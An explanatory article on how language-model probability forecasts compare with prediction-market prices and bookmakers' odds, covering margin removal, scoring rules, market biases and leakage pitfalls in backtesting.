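# Language models as forecasters and betting advisers, measured against prediction markets and bookmakers' odds

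## Odds, market prices and how a forecast is scored

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will estimate the probability of almost any future event, including election results, inflation figures and football matches. People also ask them whether to bet on these events. Many of the events already have a public price, set either by bookmakers offering odds or by traders on prediction markets, who buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Anyone can therefore compare a model's estimate with the price before the event and with the result afterwards.

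Trading on prediction markets registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, came to more than $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

### From a price to a probability

The standard contract, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) call "winner-take-all" in *Prediction Markets*, pays, say, $1 if a specific event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys it for 60 cents either gains 40 cents or loses 60. The buyer breaks even on average if the event has a 60% chance, which is why people read the price as a probability. *How are prices calculated?*, a help page from Kalshi, the dominant US exchange, explains that the exchange matches a buyer of Yes with a buyer of No, and together they put up the $1 that one of them will collect. If both believe the chance is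 60%, Yes costs 60 cents and No costs 40.

In a real market, the prices of Yes and No can add up to more than $1. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows a Kalshi market on US inflation six days before the April 2025 figure came out. A contract paying $1 if prices rose by more than 0.3% that month cost 32 cents, and the opposite contract cost 72 cents, so buying both meant paying $1.04 for a certain $1. The gap exists because the cheapest Yes and the cheapest No come from different traders, and nobody has to offer a pair that adds up to $1. The 72-cent No came from people bidding 28 cents for Yes, so the market's probability lay somewhere between 28% and 32%. At the time, Kalshi also charged whoever accepted an offer a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. On 100 contracts at 32 cents, the fee is $1.53, which raises the break-even probability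 from 32% to about 33.5%.

Bookmakers quote odds rather than prices. Decimal odds are the total a winning bet returns per unit staked, including the stake. In an example from *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020), a winning £10 bet at odds of 2 returns £20. Ignoring fees, a 32-cent contract that pays $1 if it wins is the same bet as decimal odds of 1/0.32, or 3.125.

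Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.80 on a home win in a football match, 3.60 on a draw and 5.00 on an away win. The inverses of these odds are 0.556, 0.278 and 0.200, which sum to 1.033. Probabilities would sum to 1, because exactly one of the three outcomes must happen. The extra 0.033 is the bookmaker's margin. It is fairly small compared with the margin in the odds collected for *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), whose inverses summed to 1.05 on average.

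The simplest way to remove the margin, used in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019), is to divide each inverse by the sum of the inverses. For this match that gives implied probabilities of about 54%, 27% and 19%. Some authors use "implied probability" for the raw inverse, which still includes the margin and so is always too high to serve as a forecast. Simple division reduces every outcome by the same proportion, but bookmakers may not spread their margin so evenly, and the best method is still unsettled. *Combining historical data and bookmakers'odds in modelling football scores* (2018) presents both simple division and an older alternative, Shin's procedure, and *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) proposes another.

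### Where a model's estimate comes from

A language model gives a probability in response to a prompt. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave each model a Kalshi question with its description, told it to consider base rates (how often events of that kind happen) and uncertainty, and asked for a yes or no and the chance of yes from 0 to 100.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) gave models the teams, the stage of the tournament, the venue and the kickoff time, and deliberately left out form, injuries and odds. In half of the runs the models could search the web for this information, but they did so in only 84.5% of those runs. If a search turns up the bookmakers' odds, the model's estimate is partly a copy of them. Ding and colleagues asked for a pick and a stake of up to $100 in virtual money as well as three probabilities. For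 Brazil against Norway, which Norway won 2–1, one chatbot returned 55%, 25% and 20% and put $40 on Brazil.

A model asked the same question twice may well give two different forecasts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, attribute this to missed news, fixation on the wrong base rate and randomness. Their system runs several copies of a model, each doing its own searches. A supervising model looks for points on which the copies disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and produces one forecast. Without these further searches, when a model only read the forecasts and chose a final figure, the result was less accurate than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

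The last step in that system is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that models give forecasts too close to 50%, perhaps 60% where 85% would be right, so the correction moves the final forecast away from 50%. In its simplest form, it multiplies the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by a constant. Doubling the log-odds turns 70% into about 84%.

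The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) samples a model five times and takes the median. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses a system that writes an outside view, an inside view and a contrarian view, averages the three on the log-odds scale, and then has the model criticise the average before settling on a figure. Someone who types a question into a chatbot will usually get a single run without any of these steps, so a research system's good result may not carry over to ordinary chatbot use.

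### The likeliest result and the bet worth making

Suppose a model looks at the match and comes back with 54% for the home win, 23% for the draw and 23% for the away win. Whether to bet depends on the expected value, the average profit per unit staked:

expected value = probability of winning × decimal odds − 1

| | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal odds | 1.80 | 3.60 | 5.00 |
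| Inverse odds | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.200 |
| Implied probability | 53.8% | 26.9% | 19.4% |
| Model's probability | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Expected value, on the model's numbers | −3% | −17% | +15% |

A $100 bet on the away side has a 23% chance of winning $400 and a 77% chance of losing $100. Its expected profit is $92 minus $77, or $15, which is +15% of the stake.

By the model's own numbers the home side is more than twice as likely to win as the away side, and backing it still loses money on average. Model and market agree almost exactly about the home side, so a bet there mostly just pays the bookmaker's margin. A bet is fair, as *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) defines it, when the odds equal the inverse of the true probability. So the away bet breaks even at 20%, the home bet at 55.6%, and the only bet worth making is one where your probability is above that line. MacKay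 (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, repeats the classic advice to newcomers at the races, which is to ignore the favourite and back the horse you think is undervalued. (How much to put on it is a separate calculation, for which the usual method is Kelly staking.)

The bet has an expected value of +15% only if the model's 23% is correct. If the market's 19.4% is correct, the expected value is −3%. The gap between the two probabilities is the model's edge, but the calculation doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Errors in probability also matter more at long odds. At odds of 5.00, each percentage point of probability changes the expected value by five points, so a model that gives 23% when the true probability is 20% makes a break-even bet appear to have an expected value of +15%. The result of one match doesn't settle which probability is right either, because the away bet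 loses 77 times in 100 even if the model is exactly right.

### Scoring the probabilities

Given enough matches, scoring the probabilities themselves can settle the question. The most common score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they believed. The score adds up, over all possible outcomes, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty about something that fails to happen scores 2. Giving each of the three possible results of a football match a probability of one third scores 0.667, and the models in the study by Schröder and colleagues averaged a little over 0.5.

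If the home side wins, the model's Brier score is (0.54 − 1)² + 0.23² + 0.23², or 0.317, while the market's implied probabilities score 0.324. The model scores slightly better, even though the only bet its probabilities supported would lose.

Oddly, about two thirds of its lead comes from how the model and the market divided the remaining probability between the two results that didn't happen. They gave the home win almost the same probability. An even split scores better than an uneven one because its sum of squares is smaller. MacKay objects to this property. In his example, a forecast of 50%, 30% and 20% beats one of 55%, 45% and 0% after the first team wins, although the second forecast gave that win a higher probability.

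Log loss avoids the problem because it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which gives 0.616 for the model here and 0.621 for the market. It penalizes confident errors heavily. If something happens that a forecaster had put at 1%, the log loss is 4.6, and if the forecaster had put it at zero, the loss is infinite. MacKay compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result and can no longer play.

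Both are proper scoring rules, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define as scores whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports their true belief. For the Brier score, if you believe a yes/no event has probability q and you report p, your expected squared error on the yes side is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but himself". Counting correct top picks doesn't reward reporting your true belief in this way, because 54% and 99% on the home side earn the same credit.

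If the market's probabilities for this match are the true ones, then on average the model's Brier score will be worse than the market's by about 0.003 and the away bet will lose 3%. If the model's are true, the market's score will be worse by the same amount and the bet will make 15%. This difference in score is very hard to detect without a great many matches, because the model's score on a single match is 0.32 after a home win and 0.94 after either of the other results.

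Brier scores also come in several versions. For yes/no questions, many authors, including Nel, score only the yes side. This halves the scale, so answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. MacKay halves the score and flips its sign, so that higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that both directions are in use. A score of 0.25 on yes/no contracts therefore can't be compared with a score of 0.5 on football matches. Even scores on the same scale can be hard to compare, because some sets of events are harder to predict than others.

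A forecaster is calibrated if the events they put at 60% happen about 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which separated wet occasions from dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19. MacKay gives the general formula, in which the average Brier score equals the unavoidable uncertainty in the events, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones. For the same reason, a bettor needs more than calibration. A model that copied the implied probabilities of a well-calibrated market would also be well calibrated, but every bet it assessed would lose the margin on average.

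Nobody can tell from one match whether the model's 23% is better than the market's 19%, but results from hundreds of events can show whether models' estimates beat the price or only track it. It also matters whether a model that has produced these numbers will suggest the away side when someone asks what to bet on, or just name the likely winner. The effect of the advice on the people asking matters too, because some will bet their own money on it, and a few will bet money they can't afford to lose.

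## How far a market price can be trusted as a probability

Anyone who thinks a market price is wrong can bet against it, and the bet moves the price. Suppose a Yes contract costs 60 cents and a trader learns something that makes the event more than 60% likely. She buys up the cheaper offers until the price reaches roughly her own estimate. Other people can then use the new price without learning what she knows. Economists often trace the idea that prices pool scattered knowledge to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 work.

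The strong version of the idea, the efficient market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can use that information to profit systematically after paying the costs of betting. Because of those costs, a price can differ a good deal from the true probability without offering a profitable bet, so forecasting better than the implied probability is a much smaller achievement than making money at the market's prices. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, buying Yes is profitable on average, after the fee, only if the true chance is above about 33.5%, and buying No only if it is below about 26.6%. Someone who knew that the true chance was 33% would have a better forecast than the market's midpoint of 30%, but no profitable bet.

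Even a perfectly calibrated market can be inefficient. Its 60-cent contracts win 60% of the time, but some public fact might still help predict which ones.

### What a price reveals about traders' beliefs

Economists have argued about whether theory supports reading a price as a probability. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who each have a fixed sum to bet and care only about expected profit. Such a trader bets everything on Yes if she puts the chance of the event even slightly above the price, and everything on No otherwise. At a price of 75 cents, $100 buys 133 Yes contracts or 400 No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so the market balances only when three traders buy Yes for each one who buys No. A price of 75 cents therefore means that 75% of traders put the chance above 75%, but we can't tell from it how far above they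 put it.

At a price of 75 cents, the average belief could lie almost anywhere between 56% and 94%. It is near 56% if the Yes buyers put the probability barely above 75% and the No buyers think the event impossible. It is near 94% if the Yes buyers are certain and the No buyers put the probability just below 75%. For a price p, the range runs from p² to 2p − p². It is widest at 50 cents, running from 25% to 75%, and narrows as the price approaches 0 or $1.

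Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this result depends on people staking everything they have on the slightest disagreement. They gave their traders logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling your money pleases you exactly as much as halving it hurts. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q then buys

contracts bought = y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

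and sells if the number is negative. (This is the same rule as Kelly staking.) Demand now grows in proportion to the disagreement, and when purchases equal sales, the price is exactly the average belief, weighted by wealth. If accurate traders grow richer over time, the weighting may even improve the forecast.

With other degrees of caution, the price only approximates the average belief. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a ten-point range, the price usually stayed within about one percentage point of the average. The gap grew when people disagreed more widely and when the price was close to 0 or 1. They also examined the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, while polls showed that about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Under every set of assumptions they tried, the average belief that fitted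 both the price and the polls was close to 55%.

I find the reply fairly convincing about ordinary traders, but the dispute is only about what traders believe, while someone checking a forecast wants to know what will happen.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, pointed out that supporters of prediction markets had claimed that prices predict events well, not that they equal traders' average belief. A price could match that average exactly and still mislead if most traders shared the same mistake. Only records of results can show whether 70-cent contracts pay out 70% of the time.

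### The favourite-longshot bias

Those records contain a very old error, in that bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) lose more per dollar staked than bets on favourites. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) covers all 6.4 million starts in US horse races from 1992 to 2001. Betting on horses at random lost 23% of the money staked, betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%, and betting on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%.

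Bettors might enjoy risk and accept worse returns to get it, or they might overestimate small chances. Both explanations fit ordinary win bets, so Snowberg and Wolfers tested them on bets that name the first two horses in order. For example, win bets on a horse at 4/1 and a horse at 9/1 both lose about 18%. If misjudgement is the cause, these equal losses suggest that bettors misjudge both horses to the same degree, so a bet on the two should lose about the same in either order. If love of risk is the cause, the bet with the 9/1 horse first should lose more, because it is riskier. Misjudgement fitted the actual payouts better.

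Football odds show a milder favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely results lose a larger share of the stake than bets on likely ones. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, took the average closing odds for 84,230 European matches and sorted the bets on home wins, draws and away wins by implied probability. The lowest tenth, with an average implied probability of 14%, lost 17% of the money staked. The highest tenth, averaging 63%, lost 2%.

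For the same matches, the study found no favourite-longshot bias in the Asian handicap market, where the bookmaker deducts goals from the stronger team's score before settling the bet. The bias therefore can't come from football being hard to forecast. The likelier cause is the difference in who sets the odds and who bets. "Sharp" bookmakers such as Pinnacle dominate handicap betting. They charge low margins, accept well-informed bettors and use those bets to adjust their odds. "Soft" bookmakers, which dominate the ordinary market, charge higher margins, advertise heavily and restrict customers who keep winning.

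The bias doesn't always run in the same direction. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier findings that favourites were overpriced in US baseball and ice hockey. A correction that helps in football could therefore make baseball probabilities worse.

### Different ways to remove the margin

Simple division, used in the earlier worked example, assumes that every bet on a match loses the same share of the stake on average. If bets on outsiders lose more, division leaves the outsiders' probabilities too high. The power method raises the inverse of each outcome's odds to the same power, chosen so that the results sum to 1, which reduces outsiders' probabilities proportionally more than favourites'. Shin's procedure has a similar effect but assumes that some bettors have inside information and that the bookmaker sets odds to protect itself from them.

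*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* adds a method that subtracts from each outcome's inverse odds an amount proportional to the square root of one minus those inverse odds, so more is subtracted for unlikely outcomes. The reasoning is that a bookmaker wants to be equally confident that each of its odds is profitable. For a one-sided match with odds of 1.20, 7.00 and 15.00, the methods give the following results.

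| | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal odds | 1.20 | 7.00 | 15.00 |
| Inverse odds | 83.3% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Simple division | 79.9% | 13.7% | 6.4% |
| Power method | 82.2% | 12.4% | 5.4% |
| Equal-confidence method | 82.6% | 12.6% | 4.9% |

If a model gave the away side a 6% chance, its estimate would be below the market's by simple division and above it by either of the other methods. The choice of method therefore changes whether the model appears to have an edge, but it doesn't make the bet a good one, because the away side needs a 6.7% chance of winning for the bet to break even.

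The same paper tested the methods on 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024, using odds from Bet365, Bet&Win, Interwetten, Pinnacle and William Hill. At all five bookmakers, simple division had the worst log loss of the methods that use only the odds. The new method improved on it by 0.0002 to 0.0013, though the power method did better still at Bet365 and William Hill. These differences are very small. All the methods scored about 1.00, while giving each result a probability of one third would score 1.10.

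A version with one adjustable parameter measures how strong the bias is at each bookmaker. A value of 1 means no bias, and the estimates ran from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten. The methods that correct for the bias tended to predict too few draws, while simple division got the number about right. This is probably because draws have long odds but are not overpriced as outsiders are. The choice of method hardly affects an average score over thousands of matches, but it can matter a lot for a single bet on an outsider.

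### How bookmakers set their odds

The economist Steven Levitt argued in 2004 that bookmakers set odds to exploit their customers' habits, which would make the odds less useful as forecasts. On his account, a bookmaker knows which side the public tends to back and offers slightly worse odds on that side than the true chances justify, rather than trying to balance the money on each side.

Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit–Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, works out when this pays. Take a bet with two sides at equal odds. The bookmaker collects every stake and pays out only on the winning side, so

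profit per unit staked = 1 − decimal odds × (1 − share of money on the losing side)

At the standard US odds of 1.909, a bookmaker keeps 4.5% of all stakes if half the money is on the losing side. If the losing side attracts 52% of the money on average, the bookmaker keeps 8.4%, so its profit depends on how badly the public predicts results.

The public's preference for one side doesn't produce the extra profit by itself. Suppose 60% of the money always goes on the favourite. If each side wins half the time, an average of 50% of the money is still on the losing side, and the bookmaker earns its usual 4.5%. If the bookmaker sets the terms so that the favourite loses 52% of the time, the losing side's average share rises to 50.4% and the profit to about 5.3%. Levitt assumes that the split of the money is unrelated to the result. Dmochowski's formula also allows for the two to be related, since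 bettors might be drawn to losing sides even when the odds are accurate.

In 1,139 Major League Baseball games, Dmochowski found that the public leaned heavily towards favourites, but he detected no shading of the odds against them, and the bookmaker's profit was about what a balanced book would earn. This mildly supports using baseball odds as probabilities. But a win rate estimated from that many games is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so shading of a point or two could easily have gone undetected.

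### Attempts to profit from public information

Because of the favourite-longshot bias, backing favourites loses less than backing longshots, but it is still mostly unprofitable. Bets on favourites lost money in every one of Snowberg and Wolfers's datasets, which also covered Australia and Britain, and they lost 2% in Hegarty and Whelan's football matches. These odds are biased as probabilities, yet consistent with efficiency in the sense that exploiting the bias doesn't earn enough to cover the margin.

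The best-known success came from comparing bookmakers with each other. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz and co-authors estimated each probability from the average odds across bookmakers, rather than from a forecasting model of their own, and bet when one bookmaker's odds were far enough above the average. The strategy made money in a simulation on ten years of closing odds and again during five months of betting with real money, after which bookmakers limited the researchers' accounts.

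Hegarty and Whelan regard this kind of strategy as more theoretical than practical, because soft bookmakers generally cut off customers who take only the best odds. Some of those odds are also promotions with limited stakes. By contrast, How Gambling Works' *Kalshi's Favorite Lie* explains that traders who post offers on the Kalshi exchange can't ban the people who trade against their outdated prices. For someone who only wants a probability, the lesson from Kaunitz and co-authors is that the average of many bookmakers' odds is a better guide than the odds of whichever one disagrees with the rest.

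### How accurate Kalshi and Polymarket have been

Kalshi prices are informative, but they show the long-known favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes are overpriced and likely ones underpriced. Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, all taken within ten days of closing. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The line they fitted to the data implies a true chance of about 3.4% for a 5-cent Yes contract and 96.5% for a 95-cent one. Both prices are off by about 1.5 percentage points, which is nearly a third of the 5-cent contract's price.

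This may be partly because people like betting that things will happen. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders systematically bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No.

On Polymarket, a large exchange where people pay in cryptocurrency, the average return on longshots, here contracts bought below 10 cents, depends on how it is calculated. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades up to March 2026. Longshot purchases lost 19% per dollar spent. They lost 6% if each contract counts equally, and gained 4% if related contracts, such as those on every candidate in an election, count together as one event. Longshot returns were worse in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most longshot money. The 19% loss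 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. Purchases at 90 cents or more gained between 0.3% and 0.8% before fees across the three methods.

The bias was clearest in politics and cryptocurrency, with no clear sign of it in sport. The pricing errors in cheap contracts averaged only about a quarter of a percentage point of probability, so they would barely change a Brier score, even where they cost buyers a large share of their stakes.

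Subject and timing matter more for prices in the middle of the range. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on the two exchanges to estimate a multiplier for each subject and time before closing, which adjusts a price's log-odds to match the results. A multiplier above 1 means prices were too close to 50%. The multiplier was 1.83 for Kalshi political contracts between two days and a week from closing. The table applies some of Le's multipliers to a 70-cent price, ignoring any general tilt towards Yes or No.

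| Subject on Kalshi | Last hour | 12–24 hours before | 2 days to a week before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |

On Kalshi, sports prices were close to right in the last week before closing but too close to 50% earlier, while political prices were too close to 50% almost throughout. Weather prices became too confident in the last day or two. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%, so the political result is less likely to be a quirk of Kalshi. But Le estimates that about half of the variation between these multipliers is noise, so the individual multipliers are less reliable than the overall pattern.

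Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias in politics than in most other subjects, and it was not statistically significant. Le uses individual trades between 5 and 95 cents at any time before closing, while Bürgi and colleagues use one price a day over the last ten days and include prices from 1 to 99 cents. This difference in data could explain why their results disagree, though neither study settles whether it does.

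More trading does not reliably make prices more accurate. Bürgi and colleagues split their contracts into five groups by volume and found the bias in all five. It was strongest in the group with the least trading, but among the other four it was no smaller in busier markets. In the magazine Asterisk (2026), the head of a company that sells AI forecasts published an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026. Higher volume went with greater accuracy in markets lasting 90 days or more, but there was no significant relationship in shorter ones.

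### Strong and weak benchmarks

Prices are least reliable in thin markets. The median Kalshi contract in Le's data had only 47 trades, so its latest price may be older than the latest news. Even a current quote can rest on little money. In the inflation market, only $33.60 worth of Yes was on offer at 32 cents. According to Asterisk, Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets averaged about $8,000 in trading. The price in one of them implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in a week of December 2021, and they did. That result alone is weak evidence that the price was wrong, since 3% events do happen, but with so little money at stake, few people had a reason to correct a wrong price.

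Long horizons also distort prices, because a contract ties up the buyer's money until it settles. At 5% interest, a certain dollar a year from now is worth about 95 cents today, so nobody gains by pushing the price of a near-certainty up to 99 cents. The delay also keeps longshots overpriced, since betting against a 5-cent contract means paying 95 cents and waiting. Kalshi's minimum price is one cent, so a contract on an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance can't trade below 1%.

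A strong benchmark in football is the average closing odds of many bookmakers, or the odds of one sharp bookmaker, with the margin removed by a method that allows for the favourite-longshot bias. On an exchange, a strong benchmark is the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers on a busy contract shortly before it closes. Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi's average error shrank each day and fell steeply on the last. Raw inverse odds from one soft bookmaker are a weak benchmark, and so is the last trade in a quiet market months before the event. A forecaster can beat a weak benchmark just by correcting its known bias. If Le's pattern continues, a forecaster who knew nothing about politics could beat Kalshi's prices on average by turning every 70-cent political contract into an 83% forecast a few days before closing.

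## How to compare a model with a market fairly

Most studies use backtests, in which they ask a model about past events as though it were still some earlier date, then score its answers against the outcomes and the prices at the time. A backtest takes hours instead of the months a live test needs. But even with a strong benchmark, it can make a model look far better than it is, because the model may already have had access to the results.

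The Brier scores in this section count only the yes side, so answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

### Results remembered from training

Leakage occurs when a model has information about the outcome it is supposed to forecast. Developers train models on text up to a cutoff date, so a question about an earlier event may test a model's memory instead of its forecasting ability. The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything that happened after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models on 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models did much better on questions that resolved before their cutoffs than on those that resolved afterwards, and telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 removed just 48% of the gap.

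The models' written reasoning showed almost no sign of the problem. For models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the reasoning passed a check for references to later events, but these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues took questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fall before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

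A model can score better by remembering news about an event, even if it hasn't memorised the outcome. Suppose its forecast without that memory would be 40% and the event happens, for a squared error of 0.36. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. Halving the distance to certainty therefore removes three quarters of the error. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and then test it by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes and the other's left them out. A single document stating the outcome lowered the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents lowered it by 0.063. The improvement was largest on the hardest questions.

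The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this can't work, because a model also legitimately has fresher background knowledge about the months around its cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised a result. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061. Some of the gap Li and colleagues measured may therefore come from stale knowledge on the later questions rather than remembered results on the earlier ones.

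A more informative test compares a backtest with forecasts recorded before the event. ForecastBench, a public benchmark that continually adds new questions, archives such forecasts. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with archived forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.5's lead was 0.078 larger on questions that resolved in the 90 days before its cutoff than on those that resolved in the 90 days after. This suggests leakage, but only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff. When they compared GPT-5.5 and three other models with models from other companies, they found no significant leakage in any of the four, but that test could easily have missed an effect as large as the first one.

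A company's stated cutoff isn't fully reliable either. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters, cites evidence that the effective cutoff varies by topic. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends using only events from at least a few months after the stated date, or from after the model's release.

### Results found by searching

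Many forecasting systems search the web, and researchers running a backtest often rely on the search engine's date filter to keep later pages out. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 390 Metaculus questions by searching only for pages from before each question opened. Google returned at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did for 55%. One such page was a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and was updated through 2023, which passed the filter for a 2021 question about North Korean launches. Another was a 2016 article whose sidebar linked to current news.

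El Lahib and colleagues chose 93 questions from 2025 because a search had revealed their answers. A model given only clean pages scored 0.242 on them, about the same as with no pages. When it was given pages with strong leaks, its score improved to 0.108. This difference shows how much a leak helps where one exists, not how much leaks inflate results in the average study.

The ranking of search results can reveal later events even when the pages themselves contain no later information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19, featured prominently.

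The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021. In a backtest run in 2025, the answer could only be no, because a yes could not have been settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset had resolved early in this way. They propose using a question only if every possible answer could have been settled by the time of the test.

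When a model can search the web, the better remedy is to have it search a copy saved before the event. *Hindcast* (2026) replays past prediction markets from an archive, with information cut off the day before each market closes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that researchers still have to check whether such replays agree with live results. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) instead breaks a model's explanation into separate claims, checks the date of each, and makes the model try again if any claim dates from after the cutoff. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that leaked information can influence a forecast even when none appears in the explanation.

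Forecasts recorded before the event avoid all of this, because there is no result to leak. The cost is the wait.

### Taking the price at the right moment

A live test can still be unfair if the price and the forecast come from different times. Suppose that on Monday a model and a market both give several events a 50% chance. By Friday, news has moved half of the prices to 80% and half to 20%, and the events then happen at those rates. Monday's forecasts score 0.25 on average and Friday's prices score 0.16, so the model appears to be 0.09 worse, although it matched the market when it answered.

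The mistake can also favour the model. If it searches the web on Friday and the researcher uses the previous Monday's price, the model gets credit for reading the news. The same goes for football odds, which may change when the clubs announce their line-ups. Researchers can avoid this by saving the price at the moment the model answers.

### Copying the price

A model that is given the market price can score well by repeating it. Researchers can test how well a model forecasts without the price, how well it forecasts with the price, and whether it improves on the price. The same models can rank differently on these three tests.

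In an invented example, a market prices half of a set of events at 80% and half at 20%, and both prices are right on average. But traders have missed a fact that makes the true chance ten points higher than the price for some events and ten points lower for equally many others. Model A has no relevant information and forecasts 50% for every event. Model B has inferred most of what the traders know, and forecasts 70% for the events priced at 80% and 30% for those priced at 20%. Model C has only the missed fact, which on its own justifies a forecast of 60% or 40%. If the prompt includes the market price, A and B copy it, and C moves it ten points in the right direction.

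| Average Brier score | Without the price | With the price | Improvement on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.16 | 0.16 | – |
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

With the price in the prompt, A and B have the same score, although A has no skill of its own. Without the price, C scores almost as badly as A, even though only C could help someone betting at these prices. The score without the price is the relevant one if no market exists for the event. To decide whether to bet, you need a model that improves on the price.

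Alur and colleagues report that on one set of ForecastBench questions, the best model with access to market prices scored 0.109, while the prices themselves scored 0.096 (lower is better). The model would have done better by repeating the market prices it was given. Bridgewater's own system, also given the prices, improved on them with a score of 0.075.

A model that can search may find the market price even if the prompt leaves it out, so Alur and colleagues blocked the sites of the largest prediction markets. Training text can also contain old prices. Paleka, Goel and colleagues mention a question about AI and the International Math Olympiad on which people had been betting, and publicly explaining their bets, since May 2023. They suggest that ambitious benchmarks should measure how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast, in which case researchers can give the model the price.

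### Using the same questions

Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared, and even within one set the average may not show what a forecaster is good at. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions that have an even chance of yes and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% to all the even-chance questions, and its average score is about 0.125. Another can't tell which rare events will happen and says 5% to all of them, but it has enough skill on the even-chance questions to lower its average on those from 0.25 to 0.15. Its overall score is about 0.10, which is better because it is lower.

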